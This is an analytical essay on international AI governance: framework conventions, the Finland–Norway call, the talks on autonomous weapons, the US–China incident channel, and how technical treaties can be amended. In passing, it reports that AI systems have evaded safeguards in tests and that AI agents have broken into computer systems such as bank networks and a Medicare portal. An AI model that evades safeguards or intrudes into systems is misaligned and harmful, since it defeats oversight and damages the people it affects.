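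Their preferred design is a hybrid convention, with detailed duties where states already agree and vague ones elsewhere. It would name the protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and let an institution start checking compliance immediately. If governments rejected full verification, the convention could set up a basic system that the conference could develop without a new protocol. It could also reward compliance, for example with access to markets.

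It is hard to find duties that states already agree on. Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions in favour of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but governments can endorse that phrase without agreeing on any test for it. Villalobos and Maas also suggest banning highly advanced systems capable of long-range planning. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that AI systems can now carry out sophisticated plans in the real world. A ban would therefore be hard to agree on, because developers would have to give up something they are already building.

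Hybrid treaties can also leave their hardest questions unanswered. Villalobos and Maas give the example of the 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which had detailed rules on shipping waste but left the rules on liability for damage to be set in a later protocol. Governments adopted that protocol in 1999, and it is still not in force.

The feared split into two rival treaties has not happened so far, partly because the United States opposes any global rules. A framework convention can bring together governments that want different rules, but it is much less useful when one of them wants no global rules.

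#### The CIGI proposal

In 2024 Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges in a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. According to Villalobos and Maas, the convention's aims are to realise AI's benefits and share them globally, reduce severe global risks, and make sure that somebody can make legitimate and effective decisions about AI's future. The last aim is unusual because it treats the lack of a recognised decision-making body as a problem in itself, even before governments agree on what that body should decide.

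The CIGI paper proposes a separate protocol on risks to global public safety and security. Putting safety rules in a protocol would make the convention easier to join, but a state with a frontier developer could then join the convention and refuse the protocol. Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid that would reduce this problem by putting some safety duties in the convention.

#### Singapore's suggestion

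On 26 September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should explore, as one option among several, "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He also said the world might need an institution to set technical standards for AI, as the International Telecommunication Union does for telecoms, and to carry out verification, as the IAEA does for nuclear material.

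The Straits Times reports that Balakrishnan did not want a pause and considered it too late for one, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies with frontier models. He compared shared rules to traffic lights, which drivers understand the same way in New York, Beijing, Moscow and Singapore.

One proposal, reported by CNA, is to start with scientific cooperation, comparable methods for testing models, and a way to report serious incidents quickly across borders. Countries could build on the UN's existing efforts, including its scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. This order is sensible for states that distrust each other, since they can agree on how to measure a model's abilities before they agree on what to forbid. The proponent also insisted that every country have a meaningful role, whether or not it has advanced models. This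 could ease developing countries' suspicion of safety rules, though the states with the models may resist sharing control.

### A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Five days before Balakrishnan's speech, Finland and Norway launched a short declaration. Singapore was among its signatories. The text, on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), warns that AI systems have recently evaded safeguards in tests and broken into real computer systems. It then makes three requests:

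- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain capability thresholds.

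Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed at the launch. The countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, so support extended beyond the West. The United States and China did not sign, and Britain, France, India, Japan and Russia were also not among the launch signatories.

The declaration's text is weaker than the call for binding international oversight that The Straits Times and The Business Times described. It does not mention a treaty, a deadline or a pause. It calls for mandatory testing without identifying who would require it, and it does not define the capability thresholds. The request to "explore" an institution commits the signatories to very little, which probably helped attract so many of them.

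The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the call the day it launched. On 28 October leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). Romania, which was not on the launch list, sent its foreign minister. Interest had grown, though attending did not mean endorsing the call. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that experts from interested states will discuss possible international mechanisms.

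In November, France joined five of the original signatories (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) in a Paris call for AI safety and security. Ten AI companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. BetaKit reports that the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut down systems that go wrong, but that nobody has explained how to enforce these promises. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

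### Whether AI can wait for a protocol

A framework lets governments put off difficult decisions while appearing to act. Villalobos and Maas think some harms from AI could arrive sooner than those of climate change or be harder to repair, and they doubt it is safe to begin with vague duties alone. The two main protocols to the biodiversity convention took effect ten and twenty-one years after the convention itself.

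Some of this delay comes from the subject rather than the form of the treaty. Governments tend to choose a framework because they are deadlocked over the details. The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, whose work Villalobos and Maas draw on, concludes that any protocol with specific duties will then also be slow. If so, a single detailed treaty on the same subject might have taken even longer or failed. It would be unfair to compare frameworks only with the detailed treaties that succeeded.

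That defence does little to help a country that needs a warning about an AI incident next year. If governments adopted an AI convention in January 2027, its first protocol would enter into force in October 2030 at the speed of the ozone treaties, or in May 2042 at the speed of the tobacco treaties. Even the shorter wait is almost four years, and ChatGPT was less than four years old when Balakrishnan gave his speech.

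Deadlines for protocols, as Villalobos and Maas suggest, would put governments under some pressure. But governments can fulfill a duty to negotiate without reaching an agreement. Since 1970 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has required its parties to pursue talks on nuclear disarmament in good faith, yet the nuclear powers still have their weapons.

Writing the convention and its first protocol together may work better. In November 2000 the UN General Assembly adopted the organised crime convention on the same day as protocols on human trafficking and migrant smuggling. The trafficking protocol entered into force less than three months after the convention. Governments could adopt an AI framework convention with a short protocol on incident warnings, which would need less agreement than limits on training.

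States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. Governments applied the 1947 trade agreement that preceded the WTO this way for almost half a century. Provisional application would be particularly useful for a list of emergency contacts, which governments could draw up within weeks. It would be harder to use for duties that require new domestic laws.

### Consensus and the talks on autonomous weapons

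Critics also expect a framework to settle at the lowest level that every government can accept. Its supporters reply that general duties set a minimum and leave governments free to do more. Australia went well beyond the tobacco convention's minimum in 2012, when it banned logos and brand colours on cigarette packs. Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that other governments treat the minimum as all they have to do. A protocol can still set stricter rules for the states that want them, provided that the others cannot block it.

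Whether the parties to a framework convention can adopt a protocol over a member's objection depends on the voting rule. The tobacco convention lets a three-quarters majority adopt a protocol if attempts to reach consensus fail. The parties to the climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule for adopting protocols, so they work by consensus, which means that a text passes only if no party formally objects. The UN convention on inhumane weapons, a framework with five protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, also works by consensus, so a single party can block a new protocol.

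An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. Not all such weapons use AI, but AI can make their behaviour harder to predict, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, an expert group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding. A clear majority at the conference initially backed talks on a binding protocol, with the talks to finish by 2028.

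Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate changed over the last hours:

| Time | What governments would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to codify existing law and add rules where appropriate |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
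| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions |
| 3:30 on Saturday | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for such a treaty, and his account of the closed meeting relies partly on what delegates told him. But other reports describe the same outcome. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press article published by WFTV, notes that any one of the convention's 128 parties can block an agreement.

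The majority made these concessions to win over Russia and the United States, although a protocol would have bound only the states that ratified it. Under majority voting, the other states could have adopted a strong text without the objectors. But adoption required consensus, so Russia could block a protocol even for states that were ready to accept one.

Other governments shared Russia's reluctance. More than 100 states wanted new law, while Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which cites The Guardian. China and Iran were among those that supported or were open to a new protocol. Because Russia objected, several of its rivals may have avoided having to vote.

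Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, defended the result and told reporters that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The new two-year mandate allows the experts to recommend one, but the next decision will also need consensus, so Russia can object again.

The parties to this forum last banned a whole new type of weapon in 1995, when they adopted the protocol on blinding lasers. They also adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003, so the claim, repeated by Antena 3, that the forum has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years is not quite right.

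States that want stricter rules can negotiate elsewhere. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected an American proposal to spend five years agreeing on a mandate, and pointed out that governments can conclude a whole treaty in 15 months. The ban on cluster munitions took about that long. Norway began separate talks in February 2007 after the parties to the weapons convention failed to act, and governments adopted the text in May 2008. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the ban.

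States can also take a treaty to the General Assembly, which can adopt it by vote. In October 2026, 163 states voted in one of its committees for a resolution calling for negotiations on an autonomous weapons instrument. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and five days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. China, which abstained, joined the treaty in 2020. The United States voted in favour but has never ratified it.

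## How bilateral agreements and a multilateral treaty work together

Governments can make bilateral agreements while they wait for a protocol. Those agreements continue after a convention takes effect, so two states may have duties to each other under both. The law of treaties has rules for deciding which duty applies, and negotiators can add a conflict clause, which determines which treaty prevails when two cover the same matter.

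### Which treaty prevails

Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers successive treaties on the same subject. If a clause in one treaty makes it subject to the other, the other prevails. Without such a clause, which treaty applies depends on which states have joined each one. Two states that are parties to both treaties follow the later one wherever the two are incompatible, and the rest of the earlier treaty still applies. If only one of the states has joined both, they follow the treaty they have in common.

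Many apparent conflicts are harmless. If India and Pakistan agreed to warn each other of AI incidents within 24 hours and later joined a convention with a 72-hour limit, a warning within 24 hours would satisfy both. The difficult cases arise when a state has made incompatible promises to different partners. Article 30 does not cancel either promise. The state has to break one of them and is then responsible to the partner it has let down. (Duties under the UN Charter are an exception, because they prevail over all other treaties.)

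Article 41 lets some parties to a convention change it between themselves if the convention allows it. If the convention is silent, they may still do so, provided the change does not affect the other parties' rights, make their duties harder to perform, or defeat the purpose of the convention as a whole. They must normally tell the other parties what they intend to change before they conclude the agreement.

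Both relevant Council of Europe treaties have conflict clauses that allow bilateral agreements. Under Article 39 of the Budapest Convention, parties may use their other agreements on cybercrime, including future ones, but any different arrangement they make must be consistent with the convention's objectives and principles. Article 27 of the AI convention lets parties keep applying agreements they have already made, as long as they do so consistently with the convention's object and purpose. It does not expressly mention later agreements, which would probably have to meet the test in Article 41 of the Vienna Convention.

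Article 27 also requires EU member states to apply EU law among themselves and the convention in full towards the other parties. This matters little while the AI Act is stricter than the convention, but the other parties would have reason to complain if the EU weakened the Act.

Phrases such as "object and purpose" are vague, and neither convention gives a court automatic power to interpret them, so in practice governments will mostly judge their own side agreements.

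### An incident channel with a secrecy clause

Suppose the United States and China have both joined the hypothetical convention, which requires members to warn affected parties, answer requests for records within 72 hours and have frontier models tested. The two governments then sign a binding agreement on incidents. Soon afterwards, an American AI agent breaks into bank networks in China and Vietnam.

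| Term in the bilateral agreement | Effect on the convention |
|---|---|
| Warn each other within six hours | Goes further, and no other party loses anything |
| Share complete records of what the agent did | Goes further |
| Answer each other's requests in ten days instead of 72 hours | Weaker, but affects only the two of them, so probably allowed |
| Tell nobody else about an incident | Undercuts the convention, because Vietnam has a right to a warning |
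| Excuse each other's developers from testing | Undercuts the convention, because both states owe that duty to all parties |

Vietnam never agreed to the secrecy clause, so the convention still governs the United States' obligations to Vietnam. American officials would have to break either their promise to China or their duty to Vietnam, and Article 30 does not resolve which. They might well break the duty to Vietnam, because Vietnam has fewer ways to retaliate.

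The two governments could avoid this by adding one sentence to their bilateral agreement, stating that nothing in it prevents either of them from giving a warning that another treaty requires. They could still keep the technical details to themselves.

### The convention as a minimum

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, allows the US government to make agreements that let foreign investigators send orders for electronic evidence directly to American companies. Agreements with Britain and Australia are in force. A British investigator gets an order under British law, and the American company can comply without waiting for the US Justice Department to process a mutual legal assistance request.

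The British agreement covers only serious crime, meaning offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and Britain may not use it to target Americans or anyone in the United States. Even so, it replaced a procedure that took months with one that investigators use routinely. In the first two years, Britain sent about 20,000 orders to American companies, most of them for live interception. The United States sent fewer than 100 in the other direction, because few large internet companies are British.

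Bilateral agreements under the CLOUD Act supplement the Budapest Convention with a faster process. Under the Act, a government can show that its cybercrime laws are adequate by being a party to the convention or by having laws that match its main requirements. Investigators can still use the convention's procedures for cases that a bilateral agreement doesn't cover.

States without bilateral ties have only the minimum that the multilateral treaty provides. Before the United States can enter a bilateral agreement under the CLOUD Act, American officials must certify that the other government protects privacy and civil liberties, which they would not do for North Korea and probably not for China. Close allies may also lose interest in the slower treaty procedure once they no longer depend on it. But each British order that goes straight to a company means one less request in the queue, which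 should help the countries still waiting.

### Two powers write the core

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began largely as a bargain between the United States and the Soviet Union. On 24 August 1967 they gave identical drafts to a disarmament committee of 18 nations in Geneva. They left the article on inspections blank until the following January because they had not settled whether Western Europe's own nuclear inspectors could do the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and it entered into force in March 1970.

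Other governments changed the US-Soviet draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before they accepted it. States without nuclear weapons obtained a stronger right to peaceful nuclear technology, a duty to negotiate on disarmament, and an initial term of 25 years instead of a permanent treaty. These changes made the treaty easier to accept, although the nuclear powers kept their weapons. India objected to the division between the five recognised nuclear powers and everyone else, and never joined. France and China stayed out until 1992.

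A US–Chinese draft on frontier AI could also be quick, because two delegations can settle most of the difficult points before anyone else joins the talks. But the superpowers of 1967 were mainly asking *other* states to give something up. A treaty on frontier AI would have to restrain the two countries' own companies, which is much harder for them to agree on. If they drafted a treaty that only stopped others from catching up, many governments would probably react as India did.

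### An international body that does the checking

In the 1950s the United States sold reactors and fuel under bilateral agreements and sent its own inspectors to make sure buyers did not use them for weapons. It began handing these inspections to the IAEA in 1963, starting with Japan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later prohibited its parties from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless the material was under IAEA safeguards.

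Nuclear trade is still bilateral. An American company needs an agreement between the US government and the buyer's government before it can export a reactor, and American law makes IAEA safeguards one of the conditions. One set of inspections can serve American, French and South Korean suppliers selling to the same country. The inspections also give the buyer's enemies some assurance, which they would be unlikely to accept from the supplier.

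India had tested nuclear weapons and was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but under a deal completed with the United States in 2008, it placed its civilian reactors under IAEA safeguards in return for access to foreign fuel and technology. The deal brought more Indian reactors under inspection, but critics argued that India had received the treaty's main reward without giving up its weapons, so other states had less reason to stay in the treaty.

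An AI version might allow sales of advanced chips only if international inspectors can visit the buyer's data centres. Dutch, Taiwanese and American authorities could all rely on the same inspection report. Until an international body has the power to carry out these inspections, exporters have to rely on their own checks and the buyer's promises.

### What the United States and China agreed

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Each published its own statement, the American one being the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both statements, which differ slightly. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November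 2026" in the Chinese one.

The two governments also use different names for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". The Chinese statement calls the technology AI.

#### Legal status

These texts probably do not amount to a treaty. The American and Chinese governments issued separate press statements, in different words, and neither statement seems meant to create legal rights. Form alone does not determine whether a text is a treaty, though. In 1994 the ICJ held that the signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement because they recorded specific commitments.

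Because the arrangement is a political understanding, it needed no vote in the US Senate, and the two governments could announce it at once. Either can abandon it without breaking international law. If both later joined an AI convention, Article 30 would not apply, because there would be only one treaty. Neither government could use the understanding as a legal excuse for ignoring the convention.

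#### The dialogue

The Chinese commerce ministry said China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under their trade consultation mechanism, but American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, chaired the September session, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN.

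The trade mechanism already brings senior officials together, but using it exposes the AI talks to disputes over tariffs and chips. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Beijing again responded angrily when the US later warned about the risks of doing business in China.

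In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstandings, and exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods could help each government better understand the other's warnings, even if the two never agreed on limits.

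#### The incident channel

The September statements do not define "incident". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI, or a market crash, and who would answer on each side. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into websites in either country without permission. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's.

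Triolo also points out that both governments would first need laws requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents. He thinks the channel will need technical staff, and that whether it survives a period of tension depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

Neither statement sets a deadline or requires anyone to answer. The two countries' experience with military hotlines suggests this matters. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If a treaty required an answer, a minister could still refuse to give one, but the refusal would be a breach that other parties could complain about.

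#### What happened in November

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. In China's account, Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained which decisions the reported agreement covers or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

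On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

It is unclear whether the formal exchange due by November took place. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman would not give a date or say whether senior officials would attend, the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported. A 24 November opinion article in Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, still listed the dialogue as planned for that month, so the Shenzhen summit does not seem to have counted as the exchange. UDN reported in advance that the dialogue would be held on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an account of it. If it did not happen, the delay would break a political promise but not a legal duty.

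### Positions on an international body for AI

#### The United States

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected international bodies' attempts to take central control of AI. The administration argues that such control would stifle a useful technology and weaken American leadership. There is also a practical worry that an international body could give rivals access to American developers' secrets, while most of its members would have no frontier companies of their own at risk.

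The United States apparently still accepts joint work on AI as long as it can choose the partners. Besides its talks with China, it signed a declaration in November with nine partners on protecting AI supply chains. etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026) lists them as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The planned working groups include one on AI safety and resilience.

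#### China

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to host in Shanghai. China presents the organisation as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries gain access to AI. According to etnet, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman responded to the American supply-chain declaration by calling AI the common wealth of humanity and criticising closed "small circles".

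China's proposal would give developing countries access to technology, which they want and often do not get from safety talks. It could also give Beijing a lot of influence over the agenda and create new customers for Chinese models. But China has long been protective of its sovereignty, and it might support an organisation without accepting inspections. A body in Shanghai that shared technology but could not inspect Chinese laboratories would do little to reassure the United States or India.

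#### Middle powers

Many governments without leading AI developers want a multilateral body because bilateral talks leave them out. Singapore suggested a UN framework convention, and in their September call, leaders asked countries to explore a new institution. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both that call and the American supply-chain declaration, so they evidently think they can support a multilateral body and also have closer ties with Washington.

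Some states are making bilateral arrangements with China on AI. China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement in favour of multilateral rules for military AI and a role for the UN, according to the Egyptian outlet Elbalad. In November China and Australia agreed to set up a dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications, as UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制* reports. These arrangements give each partner a contact in Beijing but do not connect the partners to one another.

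### Whether only two states matter

After returning from Shenzhen, Trump described the United States and China as the only leading players in AI, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). This is largely true. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, though its data covered only a fraction of the total. If both governments stopped their developers from training a dangerous model, few others could train it soon. A treaty among the remaining states could not make up for either government's refusal to do so.

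A two-state agreement would also be easier to negotiate and could protect secrets better, but the two states may not reach one. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told a panel that the modest results of September may be close to the most that current relations allow, VOA reports. A wider convention would face the same problem, since both governments would have to accept it too. But other states could start building the parts that do not depend on those two governments.

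#### States that supply chips

Chips give a few smaller states some power over both the United States and China. According to Elbalad, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, has said that export controls are his country's decision and opposes an American bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. If Washington and Beijing agreed on limits that relied on tracking chips, they would need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. They could try to pressure these states into cooperating, as the United States often has, but a supplier that had helped write the rules would have more reason to enforce them when its own companies lost sales.

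#### States that host data centres

Chinese companies cannot buy the best American chips, so they have trained models on American chips that they rent in Southeast Asia. New American restrictions target this practice, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Head Topics reports that the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

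Washington can use export licences to control who gets the chips without a treaty with the host country. It is harder to find out what a customer does with the chips after they arrive. The host government can order the operator to produce records or admit inspectors, but neither Washington nor Beijing can do this on Malaysian territory. Malaysia might be reluctant to help enforce a US–Chinese bargain that cost it investment and gave it no say.

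Countries that host data centres could become less important. Trump said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he carried this out, more of the world's computing power would stay in the United States, and the argument for a deal between two states would be stronger. But the exemption in his government's chip rule is based on the assumption that American companies will keep operating overseas.

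#### States that suffer the harm

A US–Chinese channel would not have warned Australia about the breach of its Medicare portal. Two governments that learned of such an incident might even prefer to keep it quiet while they dealt with the political damage. The affected state has the strongest interest in a prompt warning and can often supply evidence that the developer lacks, such as its own server records.

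The bilateral channel also depends heavily on two leaders. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to Head Topics. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts warned chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington could test the relationship. If the channel closed, the two powers would still have embassies and intelligence services, but smaller states that had relied on the two powers to pass on warnings would have much less to fall back on.

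The case for a two-state agreement is strongest for limits on training, because the United States and China control most of that activity. It is much weaker for incident warnings, because an AI agent can cause harm in any country with an internet connection. A multilateral notification system without the United States and China would miss many incidents, but it could begin with reports from victims and from the countries that host the data centres. It would also give the two countries an easy way to take part later, since they could promise to send warnings without accepting any limit on their models.

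## Procedures for changing technical rules after ratification

An incident-warning system needs a list of the incidents that states must report, and a limit on training needs a numerical threshold. Both could be out of date within a year or two. By default, changing a treaty requires the same kind of consent as making it, so most technical treaties include an easier procedure. Treaties on the ozone layer, shipping, aviation and chemical weapons provide five procedures to compare. Recent changes under these treaties took between six months and more than two years to take legal effect after adoption.

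### Ordinary amendment

Refrigerator makers replaced CFCs with HFCs, which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Montreal Protocol did not list HFCs, so its parties had to amend it to limit them. Any party can propose an amendment, and the secretariat must send the text to the others at least six months before the meeting that votes on it. If the parties cannot reach consensus, two thirds of those voting can adopt it. The amendment then binds only the parties that ratify it.

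The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment on 15 October 2016. According to the UN Environment Programme's *Kigali Story*, it reached the required 20 ratifications on 17 November 2017 but entered into force only on 1 January 2019, the earliest date allowed by its text, as quoted in Open Climate Data's *Kigali Amendment*. Under the usual 90-day wait, it would have taken effect in February 2018, so the official figure of 26 months from adoption to entry into force makes ratification look slower than it was.

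Individual states often took much longer to ratify the Kigali Amendment. The United States ratified it in October 2022, six years after adoption. UNEP's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025) counted 169 parties in October 2025, and Madagascar became the 174th country to ratify in August 2026, according to IIR's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026). About two dozen parties to the Montreal Protocol still had not ratified. If an AI convention changed its compute threshold through an amendment that each party had to ratify, some parties would apply the new threshold while others kept the old one for a decade.

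### Adjustment by vote

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) has a faster procedure for chemicals already on its lists. Under Article 2(9), the parties can adjust how much of a listed chemical each country may produce or consume. The secretariat must circulate proposals six months before the meeting. The parties must seek consensus, but as a last resort two thirds of those voting can adopt an adjustment, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.

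An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol binds every party, including those that voted against it. It takes effect six months after the depositary sends out the decision, unless the parties choose another date. The protocol prohibits reservations, so a party that cannot accept an adjustment has to leave the whole protocol. It can leave only after it has been subject to the first CFC limits for four years, and it must give a year's notice.

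The parties have used this power to make large changes. An adjustment in 1990 turned the original 50 per cent cut in industrialised countries' consumption of the main CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the deadline to 1996. A government that had ratified only the cut was therefore bound by the phase-out without ratifying anything else.

Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol take effect about eight months after the parties adopt them. The parties adopted one set on 29 June 1990, and it took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Another set, from December 1995, took effect the following August (United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996)). The most recent set dates from a meeting in Quito that ended on 9 November 2018. The UN sent out the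 formal notice six weeks later, as the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018) shows, and the changes took effect on 21 June 2019.

The Quito changes relaxed a rule by letting the parties permit essential uses of one group of chemicals after its phase-out date. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties* gives the new wording. An AI convention with a similar procedure could raise its threshold as quickly as it could lower it.

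The legal steps are quick, but the parties rarely take them. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, with an eleven-year gap before the last. The parties base adjustments on scientific assessments, which the protocol requires at least every four years, and the expert panels have a year to report. That pace suits atmospheric chemistry but would be far too slow for AI.

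### Tacit acceptance

Under the 1960 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), an amendment needed acceptance from two thirds of the parties, so governments could block a change by failing to act on it. According to *Conventions*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization (the UN agency for shipping), governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force.

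Governments finally put the changes into a new convention in 1974 and reversed the rule for later ones. A party now accepts a technical amendment by staying silent, a procedure known as tacit acceptance. Article VIII, which South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951) reprints, sets out the steps:

1. Any party can propose an amendment, which the IMO circulates at least six months before discussing it.
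2. Two thirds of the parties voting in the Maritime Safety Committee can adopt it, if at least a third of all parties are present. Parties can vote there even if they do not belong to the IMO.
3. The others have two years to object. The committee can shorten this to one year by another two-thirds vote.
4. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
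5. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that has not objected.

The process therefore lasts at least 18 months after the IMO notifies governments of the adopted text. The IMO puts the usual time at 18 to 24 months, but some amendments take longer. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* records a set of amendments adopted on 20 May 2004 that entered into force on 1 July 2006, just over 25 months later. The resolution on another amendment from the same committee session, printed in Tractatenblad (2008), the Dutch treaty gazette, set the objection period to end on 1 July 2005, so that amendment could take effect about 19 months after adoption.

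A government that objects is not bound by the amendment, but its ships could face extra inspections in foreign ports. Governments normally accept the safety certificates issued by the state where a ship is registered. They no longer have to accept an objector's certificates on matters the amendment covers. A government that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year, and the others must still accept its certificates during that period.

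### Standards with notified differences

The Chicago Convention on civil aviation keeps its technical standards in annexes. Governments and ICAO's expert bodies propose changes, and the ICAO Council, on which only some of the parties sit, adopts them by a two-thirds vote. A new standard takes effect after about three months, or later if the Council decides, unless a majority of all the parties disapproves. A government that does not want to follow the standard must notify ICAO of how its own rules differ, and for changes to existing standards it must do so within 60 days of adoption.

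On 27 June 2018 the Council adopted standards for monitoring and offsetting airlines' carbon emissions, and they applied from 1 January 2019. EU governments notified differences because the EU's own emissions trading rules did not match the new standards.

ICAO can act even faster on details that it keeps outside the annexes. The annex on dangerous goods requires states to follow separate technical instructions, which the Council can change without amending the annex. In February 2016 the Council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, and the ban took effect on 1 April, less than six weeks later.

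This procedure relies on governments to report their own differences honestly, which they do not always do. A pilot landing in a country with an unreported difference might assume the airport meets the international standard. An AI developer could make a similar mistake about another country's safety tests.

### Changing a list of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules list chemicals that states must declare or restrict. Any party can propose a change. The director-general of the OPCW evaluates the proposal, and the Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days. If the Council supports the change, the change is approved unless a party objects within another 90 days. A single objection sends the matter to the conference of the parties, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. An approved change normally binds every party 180 days after the director-general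 announces it, and no party can opt out.

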